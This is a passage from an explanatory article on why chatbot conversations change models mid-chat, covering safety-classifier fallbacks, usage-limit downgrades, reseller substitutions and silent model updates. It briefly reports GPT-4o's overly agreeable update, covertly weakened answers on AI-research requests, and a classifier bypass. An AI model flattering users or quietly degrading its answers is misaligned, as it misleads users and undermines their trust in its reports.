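A temporary switch in the middle of a chat causes two handoffs, one to the substitute model and one back. If a check flags turns 3 and 7 of a ten-turn chat, OpenAI's rule produces four handoffs, and the substitute writes two replies. Anthropic's rule produces one handoff, at turn 3, and the substitute writes eight replies unless the user switches back.

For chats in general, suppose a classifier flags each message independently with probability *f*. With temporary switches, the expected number of handoffs in *n* turns is 2(*n* − 1)*f*(1 − *f*), the same as for a router. With a lasting switch there is at most one handoff, and its probability is

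$$(1-f)-(1-f)^n$$

The first term is the chance that the chosen model writes the opening reply, and the second removes the chats in which nothing is ever flagged. Under the lasting rule, the substitute writes the reply at turn *t* if the classifier has flagged any message up to that point, so its expected share of all replies is

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(1-f)^t$$

The table uses an invented rate of 2% and assumes that nobody switches back by hand.

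| | 10 turns | 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Expected handoffs, temporary switches | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| Expected handoffs, lasting switch | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Replies from the substitute, temporary switches | 2% | 2% |
| Replies from the substitute, lasting switch | 10% | 26% |

The lasting rule more than halves the number of breaks, but in a long chat the user gets the weaker model about thirteen times as often. In practice the difference should be smaller, because sensitive messages tend to cluster. A user who talks about her distress for ten turns in a row would get the weaker model for most of them under either rule.

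The two rules also cause different kinds of inconsistency. A temporary switch can make the chatbot sound warm, then careful, then warm again, with no explanation on the screen. With a lasting switch, Claude marks the point where the model changes, and the replies after it come from one model. Those replies may still conflict with earlier ones, especially because the fallback model doesn't receive Fable's hidden reasoning, but the user at least knows where to look for the cause.

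### How often Claude switches

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is the company's own early figure, and it counts sessions, so it doesn't show what share of messages went to another model. The rate also varied widely between users, because Anthropic had arranged for most requests about biology and chemistry to fall back to Opus 4.8. A biology student would have seen the notice much more often than a novelist, who may never have seen it.

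Tests with more technical tasks produced higher rates. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 switch to a fallback model on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, 20.9% of Anthropic's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8 until the end. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but lacks those safeguards, scored 88.0%. The switches appear to have removed most of Fable 5's advantage over the older Opus 4.8 on this test.

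Anthropic has since changed the classifiers several times. At the end of June, it added a cybersecurity classifier after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the existing one. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

In August, by contrast, an update to the biology classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology became much more likely to stay with Fable, while professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to Opus 5.

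Neither announcement updates the 5% figure, and the two changes had opposite effects, so the overall rate may have risen or fallen. Upgrading to a newer model can also cause more switches. Opus 5 had no fallback for biology, but Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 biology classifiers similar to Fable's because the newer model was more capable. A user who repeats an old question after upgrading may see a switch that didn't happen before.

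### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that Anthropic did not intend users to notice. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed it in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, and researchers and developers were protesting on social media within hours of the launch.

News accounts differed on what Anthropic had hidden. Constellation Research linked the backlash to downgrades to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and other sensitive topics, and described a post in which Anthropic promised to show the switch. A reader could conclude that those switches had been secret. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that users could see them from the start and that only the limits on AI research were covert.

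Anthropic's documents support Goldman's version. In its June 9 launch announcement, Anthropic said Opus 4.8 would take over on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs". The original system card, however, stated that the safeguards for AI development would not be visible to the user and that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". Anthropic has since replaced this wording, but Willison (2026) preserved it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

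Fable would give a weaker answer itself. The original card named three possible methods:

- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- adding "steering vectors", sets of numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts or adds a small number of weights

The first two don't change the trained weights, while the third produces a slightly different model under the same name. With any of the three, a user could get a poor answer in Fable's usual voice and have no sign that a similar question on another subject would have received a better one.

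Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so they can explain almost none of the inconsistency that ordinary users notice. But a user who knew about the limits could no longer take a bad answer on the affected subject as evidence of what Fable could do.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those on cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement. In it, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests and cause fewer false alarms. The company said it had chosen the hidden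 version to release the model quickly, and called this "the wrong tradeoff".

In its revised system card of June 11, Anthropic confirms that a fallback to an Opus model has replaced the first version of the safeguard, which involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Anthropic also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. It investigated because the model appeared distressed, and found no such increase in distress with the version it released. The prototypes show that weakening a model while it runs can have unintended effects.

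Willison welcomed visible switches but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. An on-screen notice doesn't resolve his complaint, which is about who gets to use the strongest model.

### Protection and the user's choice

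OpenAI and Anthropic give different reasons for their switches. OpenAI wants to protect the person who is writing. Someone in acute distress is unlikely to consider which model handles a crisis best, and may be using one she chose for companionship or tone. If another model is better at recognising danger and suggesting help, routing a single message to it could help her a great deal while leaving most of the conversation with the model she chose.

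Anthropic mainly wants to protect other people from what a user might do. It believes Fable 5 could give a malicious actor serious help with biological weapons, and that such a person can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. A broad classifier also blocks many honest users, but Anthropic argues that the alternative was to withhold Fable from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. It also considers an answer from Opus much better for the user than a refusal.

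However, adults who pay for a particular model can reasonably expect that model to answer. The switching upset GPT-4o users in September 2025, who had only just got their preferred model back. The messages OpenAI rerouted were emotional, and a familiar voice may matter most for those. A sudden change of tone could feel like a rebuff to someone who has just confided in the chatbot, even if the new reply is safer by a clinician's standards. OpenAI's claim about GPT-5 Instant was about how well it responds to distress, not the effect of the switch itself.

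False alarms also affect some users more than others. In October 2026 Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development, so people who legitimately needed the strongest model for that work were among those least able to use it. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 at its launch but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Goldman. Anthropic has since opened programmes that give verified organisations in security and the life sciences access with fewer restrictions, which helps laboratories more than individual subscribers.

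Whether a switch should require the user's consent depends on the safety concern. When the concern is misuse, stopping the stronger model protects against it, even if the conversation then pauses and the user decides what to do next. Anthropic's pause option shows that a company can block a request without choosing a replacement model for the user. Imposing a replacement therefore has little safety justification, but many users will prefer an immediate answer, which is a fair reason to make switching the default.

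The case for switching without asking first is much stronger when a user is in crisis, because a pause would leave her with no reply when she may need one most. That doesn't justify leaving the switch unannounced, since a small label on the reply wouldn't delay it. A label might make a distressed person feel singled out, which could be a reason to omit it, but Turley gave no reason in his statement for naming the model only on request. OpenAI could also show the label later in the conversation, so that a user who goes back to a reply that didn't sound like the others can find out which model wrote it.

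## Downgrades when usage limits or capacity run out

Unlike a safety switch, which depends on what the user writes, a downgrade at a usage limit depends on how much she has already written, often in other chats. It can therefore happen in a conversation that is neither difficult nor sensitive. Providers set limits because every reply takes computing time, and large models take the most. The software counts each account's messages or tokens and checks the total before passing a new message to a model.

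Some products stop at the limit. In August 2026 OpenAI restored a five-hour limit for Plus subscribers who use Codex, its coding tool, or ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks. A subscriber who reaches it can wait or buy credits, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Restores 5-Hour Codex, Work Limits For ChatGPT Plus Users* (2026). The model in the conversation therefore doesn't change unless the user switches it.

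Some services let the user choose the replacement. In April 2025, Plus subscribers had 100 messages a week with the reasoning model o3. Barlow explained in *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT Plus a massive boost* that someone who used them up could no longer select o3 in the menu. Users also could not see how many messages they had left. From the autumn of 2025, Codex gave more warning by offering a switch to GPT-5-Codex-Mini when a user reached 90% of the five-hour limit. OpenAI said the smaller model provided up to four times as much usage.

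In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI chose to continue the same chat on a smaller model. The user still gets an answer, but may not have agreed to the change or noticed it.

### Message 161

In June 2026, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours. After that, OpenAI switched their chats to a "mini" version until the limit reset, regardless of what the messages were about.

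Suppose the tenant has a Plus subscription and has sent 157 messages since lunch, mostly about other things. Turns 1 to 3 of her chat about the deposit are messages 158 to 160, so GPT-5.5 gives the firm "no" at turn 2 and reads the lease clause at turn 3. The mini model drafts the letter at turn 4 and answers "Why did you tell me that?" at turn 5. If she had asked the same questions in the morning, GPT-5.5 could have answered all of them.

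If the limit resets before turn 6, GPT-5.5 resumes with a transcript that includes two of the mini's replies. OpenAI didn't specify whether the three hours were a fixed block or a moving window. With a fixed block, a user who sent 160 messages in two hours would get the mini for the third hour and then return to the full model. With a moving window, each message would stop counting three hours after she sent it. If she was sending messages faster than she had been three hours earlier, she could alternate between the two models, because she would use each freed message before the next became available.

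A Plus subscriber who read the replies would probably not often reach the limit of 160 messages in three hours, which is one every 67.5 seconds. Free users were more likely to be downgraded, because they had less access to GPT-5.5 and OpenAI set no fixed number of messages for them. Their limit applied to a five-hour period and could vary with their market, their usage and system conditions, so the same usage might lead to a downgrade only on busy days.

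### Fallback models missing from the menu

The mini model that answered message 161 did not appear in ChatGPT's model picker because, according to OpenAI's release notes, it served only as a fallback. A user who got a strange answer from it couldn't select it later to check whether it would repeat the answer or to compare it with the full model.

OpenAI also replaced these fallbacks on a separate schedule from the full models. GPT-5.3 Instant Mini replaced GPT-5 Instant Mini on April 9, 2026, and was itself replaced by GPT-5.5 Instant Mini on July 6. The full GPT-5.5 Instant was released on May 5, two months before its matching mini. In June, therefore, "the mini version of the model" on the help page was GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, a smaller model from an older generation. A subscriber who hit the limit on July 5 and again on July 7 could have been switched to a different fallback each time under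 the same rule.

OpenAI reported that each new mini improved on the previous one. It described GPT-5.3 Instant Mini as better at taking account of the context throughout a chat, and GPT-5.5 Instant Mini as better at following a user's changing intentions, with fewer factual problems. These improvements are useful in a model that joins a conversation late. But the release notes don't compare the minis with the full models they take over from, which is the comparison that matters to a user who is switched at message 161.

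The slower reasoning models had a separate fallback. From March 18, 2026, paid users who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking fell back to GPT-5.4 mini, which was also missing from the model picker. Free and Go users could get the same model by choosing "Thinking" from another menu.

ChatGPT could have made an offer like the one in Codex. A prompt at 90% of the Plus limit would appear at message 144, leaving the user sixteen messages on the full model. She could save those for the deposit dispute and ask the mini model her recipe questions.

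### A smaller window can remove the first turns

A downgrade can also reduce how much of the conversation the model reads. In June 2026 OpenAI listed no context window for the minis, so the size of the window at message 161 is unknown. It did list windows for the full models, so the change in size is known when a subscriber uses up her Thinking allowance and moves to Instant.

Suppose the tenant's chat has grown to 40 turns of 1,000 tokens each, 40,000 in all, and she has written it with Thinking selected by hand. All of it fits into Thinking's window on Plus. Instant's 32,000 tokens are too few, and some of them must go to the system prompt, her saved preferences, the new message and the reply. If the app drops the oldest turns first, the successor reads turns *m* to *n*, where *m* is the smallest number for which

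$$\sum_{t=m}^{n}L_t\le W-R$$

*L*ₜ is the length of turn *t*, *W* is the window and *R* is the space reserved for everything else. With *R* at 4,000 tokens, 28,000 remain for the transcript. Turns 13 to 40 fit, but the first twelve are lost, including the firm "no" at turn 2. Even if nothing were reserved, the first eight turns would be lost. The table applies the same assumptions to the other windows.

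| Setting in June 2026 | Window | Turns the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Instant on Free | 16,000 | 29 to 40 |
| Instant on Plus or Business | 32,000 | 13 to 40 |
| Instant on Pro or Enterprise | 128,000 | All |
| Thinking, selected by hand on a paid plan | 256,000 or more, including output | All |

At turn 41 the tenant writes, "At the start you told me he couldn't charge for repainting. Are you sure?" The successor model may reply that it never told her this. That would be a mistake rather than a lie, because the model received a shortened copy of the conversation that includes her claim but not the original advice. The app still displays the stored conversation, so she can scroll up and see that the chatbot did give the advice.

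A long chat loses its early turns even without a switch if it outgrows a single model's context window. If this chat had run on Instant from the beginning, it would have started losing turns at about the 29th, roughly one for each new turn, whereas the downgrade removes twelve at once. The downgrade is also reversible. If Thinking becomes available again at turn 45 and the app sends the full transcript, the model receives both the advice from turn 2 and the denial from turn 41 under the same label.

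These figures depend on the app cutting whole turns from the beginning, which is the simplest method. A product can instead summarize the older part. OpenAI uses such a technique, called compaction, to let its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max work across several context windows. A summary might keep the advice that the landlord can't charge for repainting but omit the distinction between wear and damage behind it, so the successor model would have to infer the reason.

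OpenAI has reduced one cause of the problem. It says that since August 4, 2026, ChatGPT on every plan has turned any paste of more than 10,000 characters into an attachment, partly to keep the text from filling the context window. Ten thousand characters is about 2,500 tokens of English, so a complete lease would usually be long enough to become an attachment. The user can still move the text back into the message.

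Cancelling a subscription can have the same effect as hitting a limit. Under the June figures, a Pro subscriber who returned to the free plan kept her old chats, but the context window for continuing them shrank from 128,000 tokens to 16,000. The first 28 turns of the tenant's 40-turn chat would no longer fit in the window.

### The rules in December 2026

OpenAI announced on August 6 that ChatGPT's Free and Go users would get unlimited text conversations from the following week, subject to safeguards against abuse. Its late-November help page still has that rule, with separate limits for file uploads, image generation, voice and other tools. In *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*, The Next Web interpreted the change as an attempt to keep free users from leaving for Claude or Gemini.

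Free users used to start on GPT-5.5 Instant and fall back to a mini model. They now get GPT-5.6 Luna throughout, a smaller model that is the fastest and cheapest in its family. Its answers aren't necessarily worse, since OpenAI claims that Luna makes 62% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. The change clearly improves consistency, because a free user's text chat can no longer switch models partway through just because the user has written a lot.

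Paying users can still be switched to a fallback model. In late November, OpenAI said that a chat that reached its Thinking limit "may continue with another available model", without naming the model. On the $200 Pro plan, a subscriber who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort, so both the model and the amount of reasoning change. A stronger option, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, may be available until its daily allowance runs out, but the subscriber has to select it.

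Until September 9, OpenAI automatically switched Plus and Pro subscribers to a mini voice model when they reached their limit for voice conversations. It ended this switch when it raised or simplified the daily allowances.

From December, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers have a single allowance for ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* explains that the company measures it in tokens, that more advanced models and more complex tasks use more of it, and that Instant chats don't count toward it. At the limit, the subscriber can wait, upgrade or buy credits. The notice neither mentions an automatic fallback nor withdraws the November rule about "another available model", so it is unclear what happens to a Thinking chat when the allowance runs out.

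If she continues with Instant, the switch may disrupt the chat less than it did in June. "Latest" now uses one model at both settings, so moving from High to Instant lowers the effort but doesn't change the weights. The early turns could still drop out of context if Instant's window is smaller, as it was in June.

Counting tokens also changes which chats reach the limit. Under a message limit, the 40th turn costs the same as the first. Under a token limit it may cost far more, because the model reads the whole transcript again each time. With turns of 1,000 tokens, a 40-turn chat makes the model process

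$$1{,}000\times(1+2+\dots+40)=820{,}000$$

tokens, while four separate chats of ten turns need only 220,000. OpenAI may count the re-read text at a discount, as providers do when they bill developers for cached input, and the gap would then be narrower. Otherwise long conversations will use up the allowance fastest, and those are the ones with the most earlier advice for a successor to contradict.

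Users will also find it harder to predict when a downgrade will happen. For Work and Codex, which already used such an allowance in the autumn, OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimated that five hours on Plus would cover 5 to 45 messages with GPT-6 Astra, the company's largest model, or 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna. In June, a subscriber could count her messages towards a limit of 160, but she can't predict when she will run out from ranges whose upper figure is about nine times the lower one.

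The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* reports an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that most users were unlikely to wait for a reset more often than before, though a few heavy users might. The first complaints came from people doing heavy work. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes a Plus subscriber who used up a five-hour allowance by having two files analysed, then used a reset and went through another quarter of the allowance within seven minutes. These complaints were posted on Reddit, which attracts the worst cases, so they aren't good evidence of how common the experience is.

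Some subscribers don't regard Instant as a real continuation of the service. One Reddit user quoted in TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* objected that he paid to put any question to a top model at any time, and didn't trust the quality of Instant's answers. An unlimited fast mode doesn't give him the access he wants. For consistency, though, a limit that users can see in their settings is better than a switch to an unlisted mini model, because they know when they have left the stronger mode.

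### Resellers and peak demand

A service can run out of capacity even when no user has reached a limit. It can then make people wait, return an error or send some requests to another model. This is even harder for users to foresee than a personal limit, because it depends on what other people are doing.

The risk is greater with a reseller, a company that sells access to models made by others. Perplexity, an AI search company, lets subscribers choose among models from several makers. Responses from Anthropic's API include the model's name, but subscribers see it only if Perplexity displays it correctly.

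In November 2025, Perplexity Pro subscribers who had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking claimed that their requests went to cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2 Flash, while the screen still showed the name they had chosen. The account comes from the blog of remio, a software vendor, which treats the affair as a scandal, so its tone deserves some caution.

Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, replied that an engineering bug was responsible and that the company had not substituted models on purpose. According to remio, he also said that Perplexity sometimes uses fallback models, for instance at peak demand or when the chosen model returns an error. His reply confirms that a subscriber could select one model and get another. Neither the complaints nor his reply establishes whether Perplexity substituted models deliberately, which is the point in dispute.

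Perplexity had faced a similar accusation before. According to heise online's *Perplexity CEO denies rumors of financial bottlenecks and IPO*, users claimed that the service switched itself to an automatic mode to save money by using a cheaper model. Srinivas denied that motive in a Reddit post quoted in Al-Sibai's *Perplexity AI CEO Denies Rumors Company Is Disintegrating Behind the Scenes*. Such suspicions are hard to dispel partly because a fallback at peak demand can save money even if it wasn't designed to.

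First-hand accounts show that users can establish little on their own about which model answered them. In *Ask HN*, an August 2025 thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a Perplexity user suspected that "GPT-5" there was a different model, because he knew how good GPT-5's answers usually were. Participants also discussed what the model called itself. One pointed out that GPT-5 gets its name from the system prompt, where a company using the API can write any name. A poor answer and a wrong name are reasons to ask Perplexity for its records, but they don't identify the model that replied.

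A customer of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, made a similar complaint, also unproven, in *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*. He had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 but believed he was getting a different model, although Cursor's pricing page promised that it never downgraded requests "in quality or speed". Cursor documented switching for its automatic mode but, he wrote, not for manually selected models.

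Worse answers can also come from the model the user selected. For about a month from August 5, 2025, a bug degraded a small percentage of replies from Claude Sonnet 4, and a second bug affected some replies from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, according to a status report summarised in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the software that runs its models, including one that could put Thai characters into an English answer. A subscriber who noticed Claude's answers getting worse that August might well have suspected that Anthropic had switched her to a cheaper model, when the cause was a fault in how the company was running the model she had chosen.

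## Updates to the model, its instructions or its settings during an open conversation

A provider can change the model behind a conversation while the user is away. The tenant might get her firm "no" in January, wait months for the landlord to reply, and return to the same chat in June. The page still shows the earlier messages, but OpenAI may since have replaced the model that wrote them, retrained it, rewritten its instructions or cut the time it spends thinking.

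Routers and usage limits respond to what the user does, but whether an update affects a conversation depends only on the date. Updates should therefore be easier to trace, because providers publish dated notes about many of them. However, the notes are incomplete, and some appeared weeks after the change.

### When the original model retires

When OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, existing chats stay open and continue on a newer model. On March 11, 2026, it removed the three GPT-5.1 models. According to OpenAI's model release notes, chats begun on GPT-5.1 Instant moved to GPT-5.3 Instant, while Thinking and Pro chats moved to GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. Projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions) also moved automatically, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains.

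OpenAI soon retires the replacement models too. By mid-June, it was running older chats on GPT-5.5 equivalents. It then scheduled GPT-5.5 for removal from ChatGPT on October 14, according to *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. A chat that began on GPT-5.1 could therefore be on its fourth model by mid-October.

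A user who returns to a conversation after an update sees the model's earlier replies unchanged, but the next one may differ in tone, length or substance. OpenAI warns about this on a help page, which she would probably read only after noticing something odd.

After the protests over GPT-4o in August 2025, Nick Turley told The Verge that removing it without a transition period had been a mistake. OpenAI promised to stop withdrawing old models without notice, according to ITZine's *OpenAI пообещала заранее предупреждать об отключении старых моделей ChatGPT*, which relays the interview. The table shows the notice given for some retirements in 2026. The last two announcement dates come from the earliest press reports available, so the actual notice may have been slightly longer.

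| Model | Announced | Left ChatGPT, or due to leave | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | January 29 | February 13 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28 | June 26 | 29 days |
| o3 | May 28 | August 26 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | September 17 | October 14 | 27 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 24 | December 23 | 29 days |

The retirement of GPT-5.2 went less smoothly. OpenAI retired the model by June 12, 2026, and moved its chats to the matching GPT-5.5 models, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes update (2026-06-12)* (2026). A Plus subscriber reported in *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that the model had vanished from new and existing chats with no warning in the app. Other participants pointed to a help page that promised Plus and Pro users continued access to GPT-5.2 Thinking.

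In the copy of that page from June 16, four days after the retirement, OpenAI still promised access for 90 days after the launch of GPT-5.5 Thinking. Forum participants dated that launch to April 23, so access should have lasted until July 22. OpenAI may have put a new model name into an old sentence, since 90 days from the launch of GPT-5.4 Thinking on March 5 would have ended on June 3, but subscribers couldn't have known that. The subscriber who started the thread had also found a shutdown date of August 10, but suspected, probably correctly, that it applied only to developers.

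She missed GPT-5.2's rhythm and found that GPT-5.5 described emotions "from the outside". Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that before GPT-5.6 Sol's retirement, fans also considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Some users felt that GPT-6 condensed texts too much and lost nuance, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026). These impressions come from people who were attached to the older models, but they show that some users notice a change of model without running any test.

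Turley said OpenAI removed old models in 2025 to simplify ChatGPT. It had 700 million weekly users, most of whom used only the default model, and he thought choosing a model for each answer was too complicated for the average person. He denied that cost was the reason. In May 2026 OpenAI gave a different explanation, saying that retiring models with limited use would let it serve the newer ones better.

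Users can delay a model change by choosing a model by name. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in October 2026, chats set to "Latest" moved to it at the same effort level, while chats set to GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that model. Around November 21, OpenAI was still assuring users that the rollout didn't retire older models, but within days it had scheduled GPT-5.6 Sol's retirement for December 23. Choosing GPT-5.6 Sol by name therefore kept a chat on it for up to 11 more weeks.

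Organisations can sometimes delay a model change for longer. OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users* describes a setting that keeps selected older models available for a limited period. It lists GPT-4o among them, but OpenAI's retirement page gives April 3, 2026, as the date GPT-4o left every plan, so an administrator would need to check the menu to see whether it is still available.

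### New versions under the same name

A provider can also retrain a model without changing its name. OpenAI announced six updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between August 12, 2024, and April 25, 2025, about one every seven weeks. When it announced the first, it told users it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem.

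In its April 25 note on the sixth update, OpenAI promised better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a more proactive way of guiding conversations. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had withdrawn the update because GPT-4o had become overly agreeable, or sycophantic. In a follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had first changed the system prompt to limit the damage and then restored the earlier version. A chat that continued through those days could have included answers from the updated model, the updated model with a changed system prompt, and the restored earlier version, all under the name GPT-4o.

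Withdrawing an update restores the earlier model but leaves the updated model's replies in the conversation. Suppose the tenant had asked GPT-4o on April 26 whether she should stop paying rent on her new flat until her old landlord returned her deposit, and it had praised her determination. When she returned to the chat on April 30, the restored version might have warned her against withholding rent, but the praise would still have been in the transcript.

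Some updates were not announced when they were released. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve response length. Its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. The release notes have no earlier entry for that version.

Most announced updates are about style. On March 16, 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". On May 28, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make replies easier to read and less often too long or full of bullet points. The update also removed canvas, a separate panel for editing text and code. If the tenant had returned to her chat that week, she might have received the same advice in two paragraphs instead of a list and lost the panel where she edited her letter.

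The August 6 update to GPT-5.6 Sol went further and left two versions in use under one name. OpenAI tuned the new version for everyday conversation and used it only in ordinary chats, while Work and Codex kept the old one. A subscriber who asked "GPT-5.6 Sol" the same question in an ordinary chat and in Work could get different answers on the same day.

OpenAI illustrated the change with a cyclist who asks whether he will get soaked on the way to the beach, then adds that he is leaving at 5:30. GPT-5.5 Instant answered both messages with a list of conditions. The new GPT-5.6 Sol gave a short answer each time and didn't repeat the forecast. OpenAI chose the example to promote the new model, but it also shows how noticeable such a change can be mid-chat, even when both models reach the same conclusion.

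### Changes to the instructions

A new system prompt can change a chatbot's tone without any retraining. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI revised the prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone, and announced the change in its release notes the same day. On February 10, it updated the model itself to make its replies "more measured and grounded in tone". Someone who used a single chat from mid-January to mid-February could have noticed both shifts, but would have had little basis in the chat itself for telling that the first came from new instructions and the second from a model update.

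Instructions can also affect what a chatbot does. In May 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system instructions so that the model would call the image tool when a user asked for a picture.

A more serious case involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X, including replies to people who had asked about something else. Within two days, xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts for outsiders to inspect. Published prompts let outsiders see afterwards when a change was made, but a user in the middle of a conversation would still have to know where to look.

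Users can cause similar changes themselves, because personalization settings also apply to ongoing chats. Since July 2026, paying subscribers have been able to write up to 5,000 characters of custom instructions, more than three times the earlier limit. If the tenant added an instruction for her job, such as "never give a definite answer without a source", it would also apply when she reopened the chat about her deposit. The new reply might then be less definite than the earlier one.

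Changing memory settings can also remove facts. From August 14, 2026, OpenAI let users switch an existing project from default memory to project-only memory, which excludes anything from chats outside the project. If the length of the tenancy appeared only in such a chat, ChatGPT could no longer use it once the switch took effect. That could take a few hours, so the answer could change hours after the user changed the setting.

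Temporary chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in its history, avoid part of this problem. The user decides at the start whether the chat can use memory and custom instructions, and can't change this later. If she saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and her account settings apply from then on.

The planned merger of ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes in December 2026 may cause a larger shift. TechRadar's editor asked "How are you?" in both modes and got a chatty reply with an emoji in Chat but a brief, polite one in Work. An early user of the merged version complained that it kept offering him options when he only wanted to talk. The modes may differ in both instructions and model version, so neither observation shows which was responsible. During the trial, choosing "Latest" in the model menu seemed to bring back the old manner.

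### Thinking time and faulty servers

A model can give worse answers with the same weights and instructions if its operator gives it less time to reason. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also mistakenly reduced the Extended thinking time, which people choose for difficult questions. It made another small cut to Standard on February 3 and restored Extended the next day.

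For 25 days, users who selected Extended therefore got less reasoning than before. The January reductions first appear in OpenAI's model release notes on February 4, in the same entry as the repair. A subscriber who returned to an old chat during those weeks would have seen the same model name and setting, but might have noticed a quicker reply or a mistake in a calculation that the model had handled well in December. The deliberate cuts remained after the repair, so answers at Standard didn't necessarily return to their earlier quality.

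Switching devices could have a similar effect in June 2026. The thinking-time control for GPT-5.5 existed only on ChatGPT's website, and the setting chosen there didn't carry over to a phone. If the tenant got her advice on the website with Extended selected and then asked a follow-up question on her phone, the same model could have answered it with less reasoning.

Faulty servers are harder for users to detect. The misrouting error of August 2025 sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming one-million-token context window. According to Anthropic's post-mortem of September 17, the error began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding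 tool, had at least one message misrouted.

The error also tended to persist for the same user. Anthropic described its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. This matters a great deal for what people experienced. If the software had misrouted 16% of messages independently, the share of ten-turn chats with at least one bad server would have been

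$$1-(1-0.16)^{10}\approx 83\%$$

and most of those chats would have mixed good and bad replies. With perfectly sticky routing, only 16% of chats would have been affected, but in those every reply would have come from the wrong server. The truth lay somewhere between these extremes. Some people therefore had a consistently poor Claude for a whole conversation while most others noticed nothing, which helps explain why users disagreed about whether it had got worse.

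Anthropic corrected the routing logic on September 4 and published its full explanation 43 days after the error began. It said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A person who returned to an old chat after the repair would have found the same model working normally again, with the poor answers from August still in the transcript.

### How often a paused chat meets a change

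OpenAI's announcements can be used to estimate how often an update falls between two messages. The table lists the main changes in 2026 for a Plus subscriber who always kept ChatGPT's newest fast option selected. It leaves out thinking times, server faults and anything OpenAI didn't announce, and treats the first day of each rollout as the day everyone received the change.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
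|---|---|
| January 22 | New personality prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant |
| February 10 | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant |
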